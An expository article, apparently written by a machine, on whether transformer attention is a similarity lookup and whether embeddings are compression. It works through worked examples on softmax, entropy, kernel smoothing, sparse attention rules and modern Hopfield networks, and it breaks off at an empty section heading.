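# Information-theoretic interpretations of transformer attention and embeddings

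## What do attention and embeddings compute, and how is information measured?

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. Attention is the operation within a layer that carries information from one position in the text to another.

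Explanations of transformers often compare attention to a soft lookup, in which a query picks out the stored items most similar to it and the output is a blend of those items. They also compare embeddings, which are vectors, to compressed codes for the text. Lookup has an exact meaning in databases, as compression does in information theory, so we can check both comparisons once the computation is clear.

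### One token through one attention head

When a transformer reads the text "the dog barked", it looks up each token in a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary. The row for "barked" is its token embedding, the vector that the model assigns to the token before any layer acts on it. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (Serret, 2026) gives the size of this table for two open models. It has about 128,000 rows of 8,192 numbers in Meta's Llama 3 70B and about 262,000 rows of 5,376 numbers in Google's Gemma 3 27B.

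Serret describes the embedding step as a move into a lower-dimensional space, which is correct if a token is represented as a vector of 128,000 entries, all zero except for a single 1. But about 17 bits are enough to name one token out of 128,000, while an embedding of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each takes up about 131,000 bits. The embedding therefore does not compress the token's name.

The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running sum of vectors at a position. Every layer reads from this sum through a linear projection and adds its result. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel between layers. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The vector at one position after a given layer is a hidden state. Many writers call hidden states "embeddings"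 too, but Elhage and colleagues avoid the word because the stream at one position often holds information about other tokens.

A layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel, followed by a feed-forward network that acts on each position separately. Attention is therefore the only route between positions. In the original transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, a hidden state has 512 numbers and each layer has eight heads. Each head projects the hidden state x_i at position i down to three shorter vectors of 64 numbers, using three learned matrices:

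q_i = W_Q x_i (the query), k_i = W_K x_i (the key), v_i = W_V x_i (the value)

To update position i, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key at every position j and divides by the square root of d_k, the length of a key. The softmax function then turns these scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_k

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

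The head outputs the weighted sum of the values, Σ_j a_ij v_j, which a fourth matrix W_O maps back to the full width of the residual stream. Vaswani and colleagues write the weighted sums for all positions at once as softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V, where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values as rows. In a model that generates text from left to right, a mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so that its weight is zero.

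The third token, "barked", can attend to three positions. Suppose a head gives "dog" a score of 2, "barked" a score of 1 and "the" a score of 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the value vectors are (1, 0) for "dog", (0, 1) for "barked" and (−1, 0) for "the", their weighted sum is about (0.58, 0.24), which differs from all three.

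Dividing by √d_k keeps an untrained head from putting nearly all its weight on one token. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so with 64 components the unscaled scores have a standard deviation of 8 instead of 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores push softmax into regions where gradients nearly vanish and training stalls. In the example, scores eight times larger (16, 8 and 0) would give "dog" a weight of about 0.9997. Training can still produce large scores by enlarging W_Q and W_K.

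Queries and keys are convenient for computing, but the formula does not need them. Substituting their definitions gives

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √d_k, with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

which is a bilinear form: a function of two vectors that is linear in each while the other stays fixed. The score matrix W_QK assigns a number to any pair of hidden states. In the 2017 model it measures 512 by 512, but its rank is at most 64, so each head compares hidden states along only a few of their directions. Nothing in the formula makes W_QK symmetric either, and "barked" may score "dog" highly in a head where "dog" would score "barked" low. The values collapse in the same way, since W_O and W_V act only as the product W_O W_V. Elhage and colleagues draw the conclusion that where a head reads is separable from what it writes: W_QK alone sets the weights, and W_O W_V alone sets what each position contributes once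 it has its weight.

They also found a drawback of this separation in small trained models. If a head attends to "keep" and makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because its effect on the next token depends on "keep" and not on the word that attends to it.

The rewriting is exact for an attention head on its own, but real models also apply layer normalisation, which rescales each hidden state before it enters the head. Some models, including the Llama models, also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the matrix between x_i and x_j changes with the distance between the two tokens.

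### How this differs from a dictionary

In programming, a dictionary is a set of key-value pairs. The *Queries, Keys, and Values* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* uses one with surnames as keys and first names as values. The query "Li" returns "Mu". If there were no record for "Li", the query would have no valid answer unless the database accepted approximate matches. It would then return the first name stored under "Lipton".

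*Longer Attention Span* (2025) draws the standard contrast between a hard lookup, which outputs a single value, and attention, which outputs a combination of values weighted by the similarity of query and key. *Dive into Deep Learning* treats the hard lookup as a special case of attention, with one weight equal to 1 and the rest 0, and the plain average of the whole database as another, with all weights equal. Since the same formula covers both cases, we learn little by calling attention a lookup until someone measures where a trained head falls between them. The *Dive into Deep Learning* chapter also warns that reading large weights as a selection of relevant items is only an intuition.

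Softmax attention never becomes an exact dictionary lookup, because the exponential of a finite score is never zero. It also can't return nothing, since the weights sum to 1 even when no key fits the query. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) builds exact lookup out of attention by hand. It encodes positions in binary so that a match scores at least one point more than any mismatch, multiplies all scores by 9,999, and adds a "null" key and value as the default output when nothing matches. Ordinary attention has neither the multiplier nor a guaranteed null entry, although training might produce something that works like them.

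*LOOKAT* (2026), a proposal for storing keys in less memory, overstates the similarity between attention scoring and vector database search, which ranks stored vectors by their dot product with a query. It equates the two, claiming that both depend on the ranking of the dot products and not on their exact values, but attention weights do depend on the exact values. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give "dog" a weight of 0.67, while scores of 4, 2 and 0 rank the three tokens the same way but give it 0.87. The ranking is enough only if one key scores far higher than the rest, which depends on the head.

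### Measures of information

Entropy puts a number on how spread out a set of probabilities is. For probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on,

H(p) = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

with the result in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. Attention weights are positive and sum to 1, so the same formula applies to them. The weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 have an entropy of about 1.2 bits, against a maximum of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, for three equal weights. A dictionary lookup would have 0. By this yardstick the example head, despite its clear favourite, is nearer to a plain average than to a lookup. Entropy here describes only the spread of the weights. If all three values were identical, the output would be the same whatever the weights were.

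Entropy also gives an exact relation between attention and lookup. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (2023) writes hard lookup as choosing the weights p that maximise the average score Σ p_i s_i, which puts all the weight on the top score. Adding the entropy of p to the quantity being maximised makes softmax the solution. With entropy in natural units (1 bit is about 0.69 of them), putting all the weight on "dog" gives a score of 2 and no entropy, for a total of 2. The softmax weights lower the average score to 1.58, but their spread adds 0.83 of entropy, for a total of 2.41.

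The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two distributions:

D(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i log₂(p_i / q_i)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q is the average number of extra bits needed to encode draws from p with a code designed for q. It is zero only when p and q are equal, and swapping them generally changes its value. The divergence of the example weights from equal weights is 1.58 − 1.20, or about 0.38 bits.

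Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another, on average. If a token is equally likely to be any of four words, and a signal reveals which half of the list it is in, the signal and the token share 1 bit. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare define the quantity through the divergence, a form they credit to Fano:

I(X;Y) = D(P_XY ‖ P_X P_Y)

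The mutual information between X and Y is the divergence of their actual joint distribution from the one they would have if they were independent. According to the notes, applying a function to X can never raise its mutual information with Y, and a one-to-one function leaves it unchanged. For example, a letter encrypted with a known key has exactly as much mutual information with its subject as the plain letter, so mutual information does not reflect how hard the information is to extract.

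The data processing inequality extends this to chains. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). For example, a summary based only on an article about an event cannot contain more information about the event than the article does. Xie's lecture slides for a Duke University course give the condition for equality, I(X;Y|Z) = 0, which means that once Z is known, Y adds no information about X. The inequality is easy to misapply to a transformer. Each layer's hidden states, taken over all positions, are a function of the previous layer's, so their information about the text cannot grow with depth. But the information at a single position can grow, because attention brings it in from other positions. The hidden state at "barked" starts with only the information about "dog" that the word "barked" itself suggests, and attention adds more.

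Hidden states are also continuous, which complicates measuring their information. In the last instalment of *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon treated continuous signals by dividing their range into small regions, computing on those, and letting the regions shrink. Mutual information usually converges in that limit, but entropy keeps growing by about one bit per coordinate with each halving of the region width. An entropy figure for a hidden state therefore means little without the resolution used to compute it.

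Rate-distortion theory covers compression that tolerates errors. Given a measure of distortion d, which says how bad it is to reconstruct X as X̂, the rate-distortion function is the smallest mutual information that keeps the average distortion within a limit D:

R(D) = min I(X;X̂) over all encodings with average d(X,X̂) ≤ D

Recording fair coin flips perfectly takes 1 bit per flip, but allowing 11% of them to be wrong reduces this to about half a bit. The number of bits needed also depends on the distortion measure d, so the claim that a vector compresses a text well has no definite meaning until we specify which errors count.

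### Where the two descriptions came from

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced attention to machine translation. Translation networks of the time encoded a whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector and generated the translation from it. Bahdanau et al. conjectured that compressing every sentence into that vector was a bottleneck. Their network avoided this compression by keeping one vector per source word. For each word of the translation, it computed softmax weights over all of these vectors, in what they called a soft search. They interpreted each weight as the probability that the target word aligns with a given source word, which makes the weighted sum of the vectors an expected value.

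With training sentences of up to 50 words, the change raised the English-to-French BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 17.82 to 26.75. The gain was largest on long sentences. Bahdanau and colleagues considered the softness itself an advantage. To translate "the man" as "l'homme", the network needs information from "man" to choose among "le", "la", "les" and "l'", and a hard match from "the" to "l'" would leave that information out.

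Their network used the same vectors for matching and for content. Separate keys and values came from work on memory networks, which attach a readable store to a neural network. In *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents*, Miller, Fisch and colleagues (2016) stored facts about films with the subject and relation as the key ("Blade Runner", "directed by") and the object as the value ("Ridley Scott"). The network weighted the values using a softmax over how well each key matched the question. It answered 93.9% of questions correctly from a database of such facts, compared with 78.5% for a memory network without separate keys and values. Miller and colleagues chose by hand what went into each key so that it would resemble the question, whereas a transformer learns to compute its keys during training.

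*Frustratingly Short Attention Spans in Neural Language Modeling* (Daniluk, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017) applied separate keys and values to language modelling. This lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 82.0 to 78.2 on Wikipedia text, and adding a third vector used only for prediction lowered it to 75.8. The architecture can be described in terms of memory and retrieval, but the trained model made little use of its memory and mostly attended to the previous five positions. A simpler network that concatenated a few recent outputs, without attention, reached 75.9.

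A few months later Vaswani and colleagues defined attention in general as a mapping from a query and a set of key-value pairs to an output, and their wording is the one that spread. They called the score a "compatibility function". Serret, like many later writers, calls it a similarity metric, which is a stronger claim. The compression account of embeddings also descends from the distributional word vectors that researchers fitted to counts of which words occur near each other.

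Two claims come out of this history. The retrieval claim is that an attention head looks up content by similarity, putting most of its weight on the one or few positions whose keys are most like the query and outputting the content stored there. The attention formula guarantees only that the output is a weighted average of values. Whether the weights follow similarity and concentrate on a few positions depends on the learned matrices, so the evidence has to come from trained models. The compression claim is that token embeddings and hidden states are shortened versions of text or of its statistics that drop detail and keep what helps predict the next token. To test this claim, researchers have to specify what the vector is supposed to compress and measure how many bits it retains under a stated measure of distortion.

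## In what sense is attention a weighted average by similarity?

The retrieval claim is that attention weights follow the similarity between the query and each key. An older statistical method is designed to average by similarity, and writing attention in the same form shows where the two agree.

### From dot products to distances

Suppose a few weather stations report the temperature and we want an estimate for a village between them. The Nadaraya-Watson estimator, which Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson each published in 1964, averages the readings and gives nearer stations more weight:

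v̂(q) = Σ_j K(q − k_j) v_j / Σ_m K(q − k_m)

Here q is the position of the village, k_j is the position of station j, and v_j is its reading. The kernel K turns the gap between two positions into a nonnegative weight. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, K(u) = exp(−|u|²/(2h²)), whose bandwidth h sets how quickly the weight falls off. A station one bandwidth away gets 61% of the weight of a station in the village, and a station two bandwidths away gets 14%. Statisticians call this estimator a kernel smoother.

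Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, described attention as a kernel smoother whose kernel is exp(q·k_j/√d_k). This kernel contains a dot product where the Gaussian has a distance, but the two are related. The squared distance between a query and a key expands to

|q − k_j|² = |q|² − 2 q·k_j + |k_j|²

and solving for the dot product gives

q·k_j = ½|q|² + ½|k_j|² − ½|q − k_j|²

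Dividing by √d_k and taking the exponential turns this sum into a product:

exp(q·k_j/√d_k) = exp(|q|²/(2√d_k)) · exp(|k_j|²/(2√d_k)) · exp(−|q − k_j|²/(2√d_k))

The factor with |q|² is the same for every key, so it cancels when softmax divides by the sum. The factor with the distance is a Gaussian kernel with h² = √d_k. The remaining factor, exp(|k_j|²/(2√d_k)), depends only on the key's length. Softmax attention is therefore Gaussian smoothing with an extra weight on each key that increases with the key's length.

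With 64-component keys, √d_k is 8. If two keys are equally far from the query and have norms (lengths) of 4 and 3, the longer one gets exp((16 − 9)/16), or about 1.55, times the weight of the shorter. This ratio depends on the difference between the squared norms, so the same gap in length matters more for longer keys. For norms of 9 and 8, which are typical if the 64 components have variance 1, the ratio is about 2.9.

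The extra factor can give another key more weight than one identical to the query. For a query of norm 4, an identical key scores 16/8 = 2, while a key that points the same way but has norm 6 scores 24/8 = 3. The longer key therefore gets about 2.7 times the weight of the identical one, whereas a Gaussian smoother would always give the identical key more weight.

If all keys have the same norm, the factor cancels and attention is exactly a Gaussian smoother. Dive into Deep Learning's *Attention Scoring Functions* uses the same expansion and notes that normalisation layers often produce activations of constant norm. In a standard transformer, however, layer normalisation acts on the hidden state before the key projection. W_K can stretch some directions more than others, so hidden states with equal norms can still produce keys with unequal norms. Rotating queries and keys by position, as the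 Llama models do, changes the distances between them but not their norms, so the extra factor is unchanged.

*Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) obtains the exact match by assuming that queries and keys all have norm 1. The bandwidth is then the fourth root of d_k, about 2.8 for 64 components. This is very wide, because two vectors of norm 1 are at most 2 apart. A key identical to the query would get only 1.28 times the weight of a key pointing the opposite way. With these norms, a head needs a divisor smaller than √d_k to give some keys much more weight than others.

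A transformer can also do Gaussian smoothing with keys of unequal length if its inputs include quadratic terms. In *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, Goel and Bartlett (2023) proved that one softmax attention block can represent a Gaussian smoother exactly when each input vector lists a point's coordinates and all their squares and pairwise products. The score can then include the squared terms that a plain dot product lacks. For the simplest Gaussian kernel, one extra coordinate would be enough. Appending −½|k|² to each key and 1 to each query changes the dot product to q·k − ½|k|², which cancels the norm factor.

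Goel and Bartlett used their construction to approximate the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving system from noisy measurements. They could make the approximation as close as they liked by narrowing the kernel until nearly all the weight fell on the most recent estimate, which left the block doing almost no averaging. They set the block's parameters by hand and left open what a transformer would learn from data.

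### Softmax as a compromise between score and entropy

Softmax weights also maximise the average score plus entropy, and the proof does not mention distance. Write r_j = q·k_j for the score before division and T = √d_k for the divisor, which physicists and machine learning researchers call the temperature. With the undivided scores, the quantity to maximise over all weights p that sum to 1 is

Σ_j p_j r_j + T·H(p)

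where H is the entropy in natural units. Litman (2025), in *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport*, solves the problem with a Lagrange multiplier λ for the condition that the weights sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each p_j to zero gives

r_j − T(log p_j + 1) − λ = 0

p_j = exp(r_j/T) · exp(−1 − λ/T)

The last factor is the same for all keys, and requiring the weights to sum to 1 fixes its value, which gives softmax. The solution is unique because the entropy is strictly concave. Softmax never assigns a weight of exactly zero because the slope of the entropy becomes infinite as a weight approaches zero, so moving a little weight onto a key that has none always raises the total being maximized.

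The same result follows from the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If a stands for the softmax weights and Z for the sum of the exponentials exp(r_j/T), then for any weights p,

Σ_j p_j r_j + T·H(p) = T log Z − T·D(p‖a)

with D in natural units. The divergence is zero only at p = a, so any other choice of weights falls short by exactly T·D(p‖a). In the running example, with a temperature of 1, putting all the weight on "dog" falls short by 0.41.

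Litman interprets this as an optimal transport problem, in which mass is moved from sources to targets at the lowest total cost. The query is a single source with one unit of mass, the keys are the targets, and sending one unit of mass to key j costs −q·k_j. Classical transport problems fix both the amount leaving each source and the amount arriving at each target, but attention fixes only the amount leaving, so Litman calls the problem one-sided and describes it as a degenerate case.

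Ordinary attention fixes the total weight each query gives but does not limit the total each key receives, so every query in a text may put most of its weight on the same key. Some attention layers, often called Sinkhorn attention, fix both totals, which requires an iterative calculation.

Litman also replaces the entropy with a penalty for moving away from a chosen distribution π, namely T·D(p‖π). The solution becomes

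p_j = π_j exp(r_j/T) / Σ_m π_m exp(r_m/T)

which has the form of Bayes' rule, with π as the prior. ALiBi, a method that lowers the score of a key in proportion to its distance in the text, fits this form with a prior that favours nearby tokens. So does the norm factor. If we take −½|q − k_j|² as the score, ordinary attention is the solution for a prior proportional to exp(|k_j|²/(2√d_k)). A long key starts with an advantage before the head has compared it with any query.

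Litman's derivation assumes dot-product scores and Shannon entropy without justifying either choice, although Litman presents the result as a first-principles justification of attention. The derivation shows that softmax is optimal for one particular objective, and a designer could reasonably choose another. For example, if we subtract ½Σ_j p_j² from the average score instead of adding entropy, the solution is sparsemax, which gives many keys a weight of exactly zero.

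### Sparse attention as a choice of kernel

Exact zeros can be useful because many very small softmax weights add up. If one key scores 5 points above each of the others, softmax gives it 60% of the weight when there are 100 other keys, but only 1.5% when there are 10,000. A kernel that drops to zero beyond a certain distance avoids this.

Santos and colleagues worked out which sparse attention rules correspond to which of these compact kernels. When queries and keys have norm 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2q·k, so a kernel that falls linearly with squared distance also rises linearly with the score:

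1 − |q − k|²/h² = (2/h²)(q·k − (1 − h²/2))

Cutting this off at zero gives the Epanechnikov kernel. Only keys whose score exceeds the threshold 1 − h²/2 get weight, in proportion to the excess. With a fixed bandwidth, this is normalised ReLU attention, whose weights are undefined (zero divided by zero) when no key exceeds the threshold.

Sparsemax avoids the problem by choosing the bandwidth for each query so that the excesses, divided by the temperature, sum to 1. The neighbourhood widens when few keys are close to the query and narrows when many are. Raising the cut-off kernel to a higher power gives the entmax rules, which lie between sparsemax and softmax. In the table, u is the distance between query and key, the polynomial kernels are zero beyond h, and the last column applies each rule to the running example's scores of 2, 1 and 0.

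| Kernel | Attention rule | Weights for scores 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, exp(−u²/(2h²)) | softmax | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Triweight, (1 − u²/h²)³ | 4/3-entmax | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 |
| Biweight, (1 − u²/h²)² | 1.5-entmax | 0.83, 0.17, 0 |
| Epanechnikov, 1 − u²/h², new bandwidth for each query | sparsemax | 1, 0, 0 |
| Gaussian, cut off after the two nearest keys | top-2 softmax | 0.73, 0.27, 0 |
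| Uniform over the two nearest keys | top-2 average | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

As the power grows, the rule approaches softmax. The same scores can therefore produce a spread-out average or an exact lookup, depending on the kernel. Some of these compact kernels had already appeared in work on Hopfield networks, an older model of associative memory.

To test the rules, Santos and colleagues trained small models (under a billion parameters) with Memory Mosaics, an architecture that uses the same normalised vector as query and key, which makes the kernel interpretation exact. On simple children's stories, the entmax rules and sparsemax had a lower prediction error than softmax in models with one and eight layers. With 12 layers the difference nearly disappeared, and only normalised ReLU and the uniform top-k average remained clearly worse.

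In another test, models had to infer the rules of an artificial language from example strings. After training on 1,000 examples, the sparsemax version predicted the last token correctly 94.2% of the time, compared with 93.9% for softmax. With 40,000 examples, both reached 95.4%. A standard transformer scored 54.5% with 1,000 examples and 95.5% with 40,000, so with little data the architecture mattered far more than the kernel.

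Sparse rules helped most with long inputs. In one task, the model had to recall values stored under given keys, in sequences up to 64 times as long as those it had trained on. At 16 times the training length, 4/3-entmax answered 89% of the sequences without a mistake, compared with 68% for softmax restricted to the 32 best keys and 1% for a transformer with ALiBi. Results on sorting were less consistent. On lists twice the training length, 4/3-entmax reached 98% and the restricted softmax 80%, but 1.5-entmax averaged only 39% over three training runs, although one run got everything right. Large language models are far bigger and give queries and keys separate projections, so it is hard to conclude much about them from these results.

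### Similar in what sense?

Both derivations take the scores as given. The entropy argument works for any scores, whether or not they measure similarity. Conversely, any positive weights p_j that sum to 1 are the softmax weights for the scores r_j = T log p_j. Even a head that gave most of its weight to the least relevant token would therefore maximise average score plus T times entropy.

The distance in the Gaussian derivation is between a query and a key, which are different projections of the hidden states, so a small distance doesn't imply that the hidden states are similar. Suppose the hidden states of "dog" and "barked" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), W_K leaves them unchanged, and W_Q rotates them a quarter turn clockwise. The query of "barked" is then (1, 0), which is the same as the key of "dog" and far from its own key. Both keys have norm 1, so the head is an exact Gaussian smoother, but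 "barked" still gives more weight to "dog", whose hidden state is at right angles to its own, than to itself.

The score in this example also depends on direction. The undivided score is 1 from "barked" to "dog" and −1 from "dog" to "barked". In textbooks on kernel methods, a kernel must be symmetric, so that κ(x, y) = κ(y, x), and positive semi-definite, which means that for any set of points and any coefficients c_i the sum Σ_ij c_i c_j κ(x_i, x_j) is never negative. Together these conditions guarantee that κ(x, y) is the dot product of φ(x) and φ(y) for a single feature map φ. Attention is a kernel only in the weaker sense used in kernel smoothing, which requires just non-negative weights with a positive sum.

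*Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (Wright and Gonzalez, 2021) shows that two feature maps replace the single one. Expanding the exponential as a power series turns the attention kernel into a dot product between two infinitely long lists of features, one computed from the hidden state that attends and the other from the hidden state it attends to.

They also proved that if small neural networks produce the queries and keys, and the vectors are long enough, the dot product can approximate any continuous function of the two inputs, including one that gives high scores to opposites or to verbs paired with their subjects. Real heads use linear projections of fixed size, so a single head can represent far fewer functions, although earlier layers can change the hidden states before they reach it. The theorem makes the similarity account harder to test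 in the abstract, because an architecture that can represent almost any relation between two tokens is compatible with almost any attention pattern.

Experiments on small models suggest that attention can perform well without asymmetry. Tsai and colleagues compared models with separate query and key projections to models that used one matrix for both, which makes the kernel symmetric. With the shared matrix, German-to-English translation scored 33.78 BLEU instead of 33.98, and perplexity on Wikipedia text was 24.01 instead of 24.10 (lower is better). Those language models still treated position asymmetrically, but a variant with symmetric kernels for both content and position reached a perplexity of 24.28 and 34.71 BLEU. The scores come from the best of five training runs, so differences this small may be noise.

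Replacing the dot product with a true Gaussian kernel, which removes the norm factor, also changed little. With separate projections, the results were 34.26 BLEU and a perplexity of 24.13. Models that used the dot product without exponentiating it failed to train, which Tsai and colleagues attribute to negative scores that a smoother cannot use as weights.

Wright and Gonzalez ran similar comparisons with five training runs each. The standard kernel scored 30.41 BLEU on German-to-English and 35.11 on English-to-French, close to the Gaussian's 30.32 and 35.57. They also tried a kernel equal to the distance between query and key, which, as they define it, gives the most distant key the most weight. It did badly at translation, scoring 19.45 and 28.41 BLEU, but on one sentiment classification task it scored 76.8% against the standard kernel's 76.7%. Training can place useful keys far from the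 query because W_Q and W_K are unconstrained, though a task this simple may depend little on how attention distributes its weight.

None of these results tells us what relation an ordinary head learns, only that several kernels leave room for a useful one. The training rule gives a better idea of what drives the scores. Let u_j be the rate at which the model's prediction error falls as key j gains weight. Litman derives the gradient of the error L with respect to a score:

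∂L/∂r_j = −(a_j/T)(u_j − Σ_m a_m u_m)

Training moves scores against this gradient, so a key's score rises when its value is more useful than the weighted average of all the values and falls when it is less useful. The update is proportional to a_j, so the scores of keys with almost no weight change slowly. The bracket contains no term for closeness between query and key. If a head matches tokens with similar content, that is because matching them improved the predictions, and finding out whether this happens requires measuring trained queries and keys.

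*Supervised learning pays attention* (Craig and Tibshirani, 2025) makes the same distinction for statistical data. In its method, two rows of a table count as similar only if they share features that help predict the outcome. This similarity is measured by how often a random forest (a collection of decision trees) sorts both rows into the same final group. Ordinary kernel regression instead measures closeness in the input features, whether or not they matter for the outcome. For each new case, the method fits a separate regression that weights the existing rows by the learned similarity, then blends it with a regression that weights all rows equally. The blend predicted better than the equally weighted regression on 11 of 12 public datasets.

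## Is an attention layer an associative memory?

An associative memory returns a stored pattern when given a partial or noisy version of it. Averaging stored patterns by similarity is a weaker property, since the average may match none of them. The usual argument that attention qualifies as an associative memory starts from the Hopfield network, which John Hopfield published in 1982.

### The Hopfield network, old and new

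A Hopfield network has N units, each either +1 or −1, and a pattern is one setting of all the units. To store patterns, the network gives each pair of units i and j a coupling J_ij, which is the sum of x_i x_j over the patterns, divided by N. To recall a pattern, the network starts from a damaged version and updates the units one at a time, setting each to the sign of its input, Σ_j J_ij s_j. Because the couplings are symmetric, every flip lowers the energy −½ Σ_ij J_ij s_i s_j, so the network always settles in a local minimum. In *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, Dehghani (2026) stored 18 random patterns in 400 units, flipped 28% of the units in one pattern, and found that the network restored it completely. The network also has minima that are not stored patterns, such as the majority vote of three stored patterns. Recall of random patterns breaks down when the network stores more than about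 0.138N patterns, or 55 for 400 units.

The limit comes from interference. The energy sums the squared overlaps between the current state and each stored pattern, so many small accidental overlaps can together outweigh the overlap with the right pattern. Krotov and Hopfield (2016) replaced the square with higher powers, and Demircigil and colleagues (2017) replaced it with an exponential, which lets the best match dominate the sum. The exponential version can store about 2^(N/2) patterns, but its units are still binary.

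Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need*, extended it to continuous vectors. If the columns of a matrix X are the stored patterns x_i and ξ is the current state, their energy is

E(ξ) = −(1/β) log Σ_i exp(β x_iᵀξ) + ½|ξ|² + constant

With T = 1/β, the logarithmic part (without its minus sign) is T log Z, the highest possible value of average score plus T times entropy. The squared length keeps the state from growing without limit. The gradient of the energy is ξ − X softmax(βXᵀξ), so a gradient step of size 1 gives the update

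ξ_new = X softmax(βXᵀξ)

The update computes a softmax-weighted average of the stored patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that repeating it makes the energy converge to its value at a stationary point, which may be a local minimum or a saddle point.

### Three patterns, two temperatures

Let the stored patterns be A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, 0), and let the query be (0.8, 0.4), a noisy version of A. Its dot products with the patterns are 0.8, 0.4 and −0.8.

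At β = 0.5 the scores become 0.4, 0.2 and −0.4, with exponentials of 1.49, 1.22 and 0.67. Dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20, and the new state is 0.44·A + 0.36·B + 0.20·C = (0.24, 0.36). At β = 10 the scores are 8, 4 and −8, and A gets 98% of the weight.

| β | Weights on A, B, C | After one update | After many updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44, 0.36, 0.20 | (0.24, 0.36) | (0, 0.38) |
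| 10 | 0.98, 0.02, almost 0 | (0.98, 0.02) | (0.99995, 0.00005) |

With the low β, the network ends near the average of the patterns, (0, 0.33), and the result no longer reflects the query's resemblance to A. With the high β, it retrieves A almost exactly. For two-component keys, attention would use β = 1/√2 (about 0.71), which also ends near the average. Between these extremes, Ramsauer and colleagues describe metastable states, in which the network settles near the average of a group of similar patterns.

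### How much can it store?

Whether the network retrieves pattern i depends on its separation,

Δ_i = x_iᵀx_i − max_{j≠i} x_iᵀx_j

which is the lead the pattern has over its nearest rival when the pattern itself is the query. In the example, A has a separation of 1. For N patterns with a largest norm of M, and for a query and fixed point close enough to the pattern, Ramsauer and colleagues show that the fixed point x_i* satisfies

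|x_i − x_i*| ≤ 2e(N − 1)M exp(−βΔ_i)

For A at β = 10, the bound is 0.0005 and the actual distance is 0.00006. At β = 0.5, the bound is 6.6, which is uninformative because vectors of norm 1 are at most 2 apart.

Their capacity theorem concerns random patterns on a sphere of radius K√(d − 1) in d dimensions. The network stores a pattern if a sphere around the pattern contains a single fixed point, every state in that sphere converges to it, and the spheres of different patterns do not overlap. With probability 1 − p, the network can store at least

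√p · c^((d−1)/4)

patterns, where c depends mainly on β and K. As long as c stays above 1, the number grows exponentially with d.

The guaranteed capacity is small for modest dimensions. Ramsauer and colleagues give c = 3.15 for one setting with 20 dimensions and c = 1.37 for another with 75, both with p = 0.001, which guarantees only about 7 and 11 patterns. With attention's usual scaling (64-component keys, β = 1/8) and keys of norm 8, the bound falls below one pattern, and tripling the norm raises it to about 8. The true capacity may be much higher, since this is a lower bound. But we can infer little about a particular head from the exponential capacity result until we know the norms of its keys and how well separated they are.

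### When one update equals one attention step

To turn the Hopfield update into attention, Ramsauer and colleagues take the keys as stored patterns, the query as the state, and 1/√d_k as β. The softmax weights then equal the attention weights, but the outputs differ because the Hopfield update averages keys, while attention averages values.

They close this gap by multiplying the result by one more matrix. The outputs match if every value is the same linear function of its key, v_j = A k_j. But a transformer computes values directly from the hidden states through W_V, so such a matrix A exists only if W_V maps to zero every direction that W_K maps to zero, which the architecture does not require. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (Santos, Niculae and colleagues, 2024) states the match for a simpler case, a single head whose projections are all identity matrices.

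Ramsauer and colleagues also sorted the heads of BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, into four classes by how many keys receive most of the weight. For each head, they found the smallest number of keys whose weights add up to at least 0.90 and took the median over many inputs. For example, this number is 2 for the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. On inputs of 512 tokens, the classes were more than 256 keys, 65 to 256, 17 to 64, and at most 16.

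Heads in the first layer mostly averaged over more than half of the input. Many heads in layers 3 to 5 were in the second-broadest class, many in layers 6 to 8 were in the narrowest, and many in the last layers averaged over a medium-sized share of the input. Ramsauer and colleagues also trained a smaller BERT, in which many middle-layer heads moved into the narrowest class after 9,000 to 10,000 training steps, just as the training error fell sharply. They left open whether the move was useful or an artefact.

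They concluded that most heads operate in metastable states, averaging over some of the stored patterns rather than retrieving a single one. Even the narrowest class allows up to 16 keys. The count measures only how concentrated the attention is, so a head that always attends to the previous token would look like a retrieving head regardless of what that token contained.

### Attention from overlapping circles

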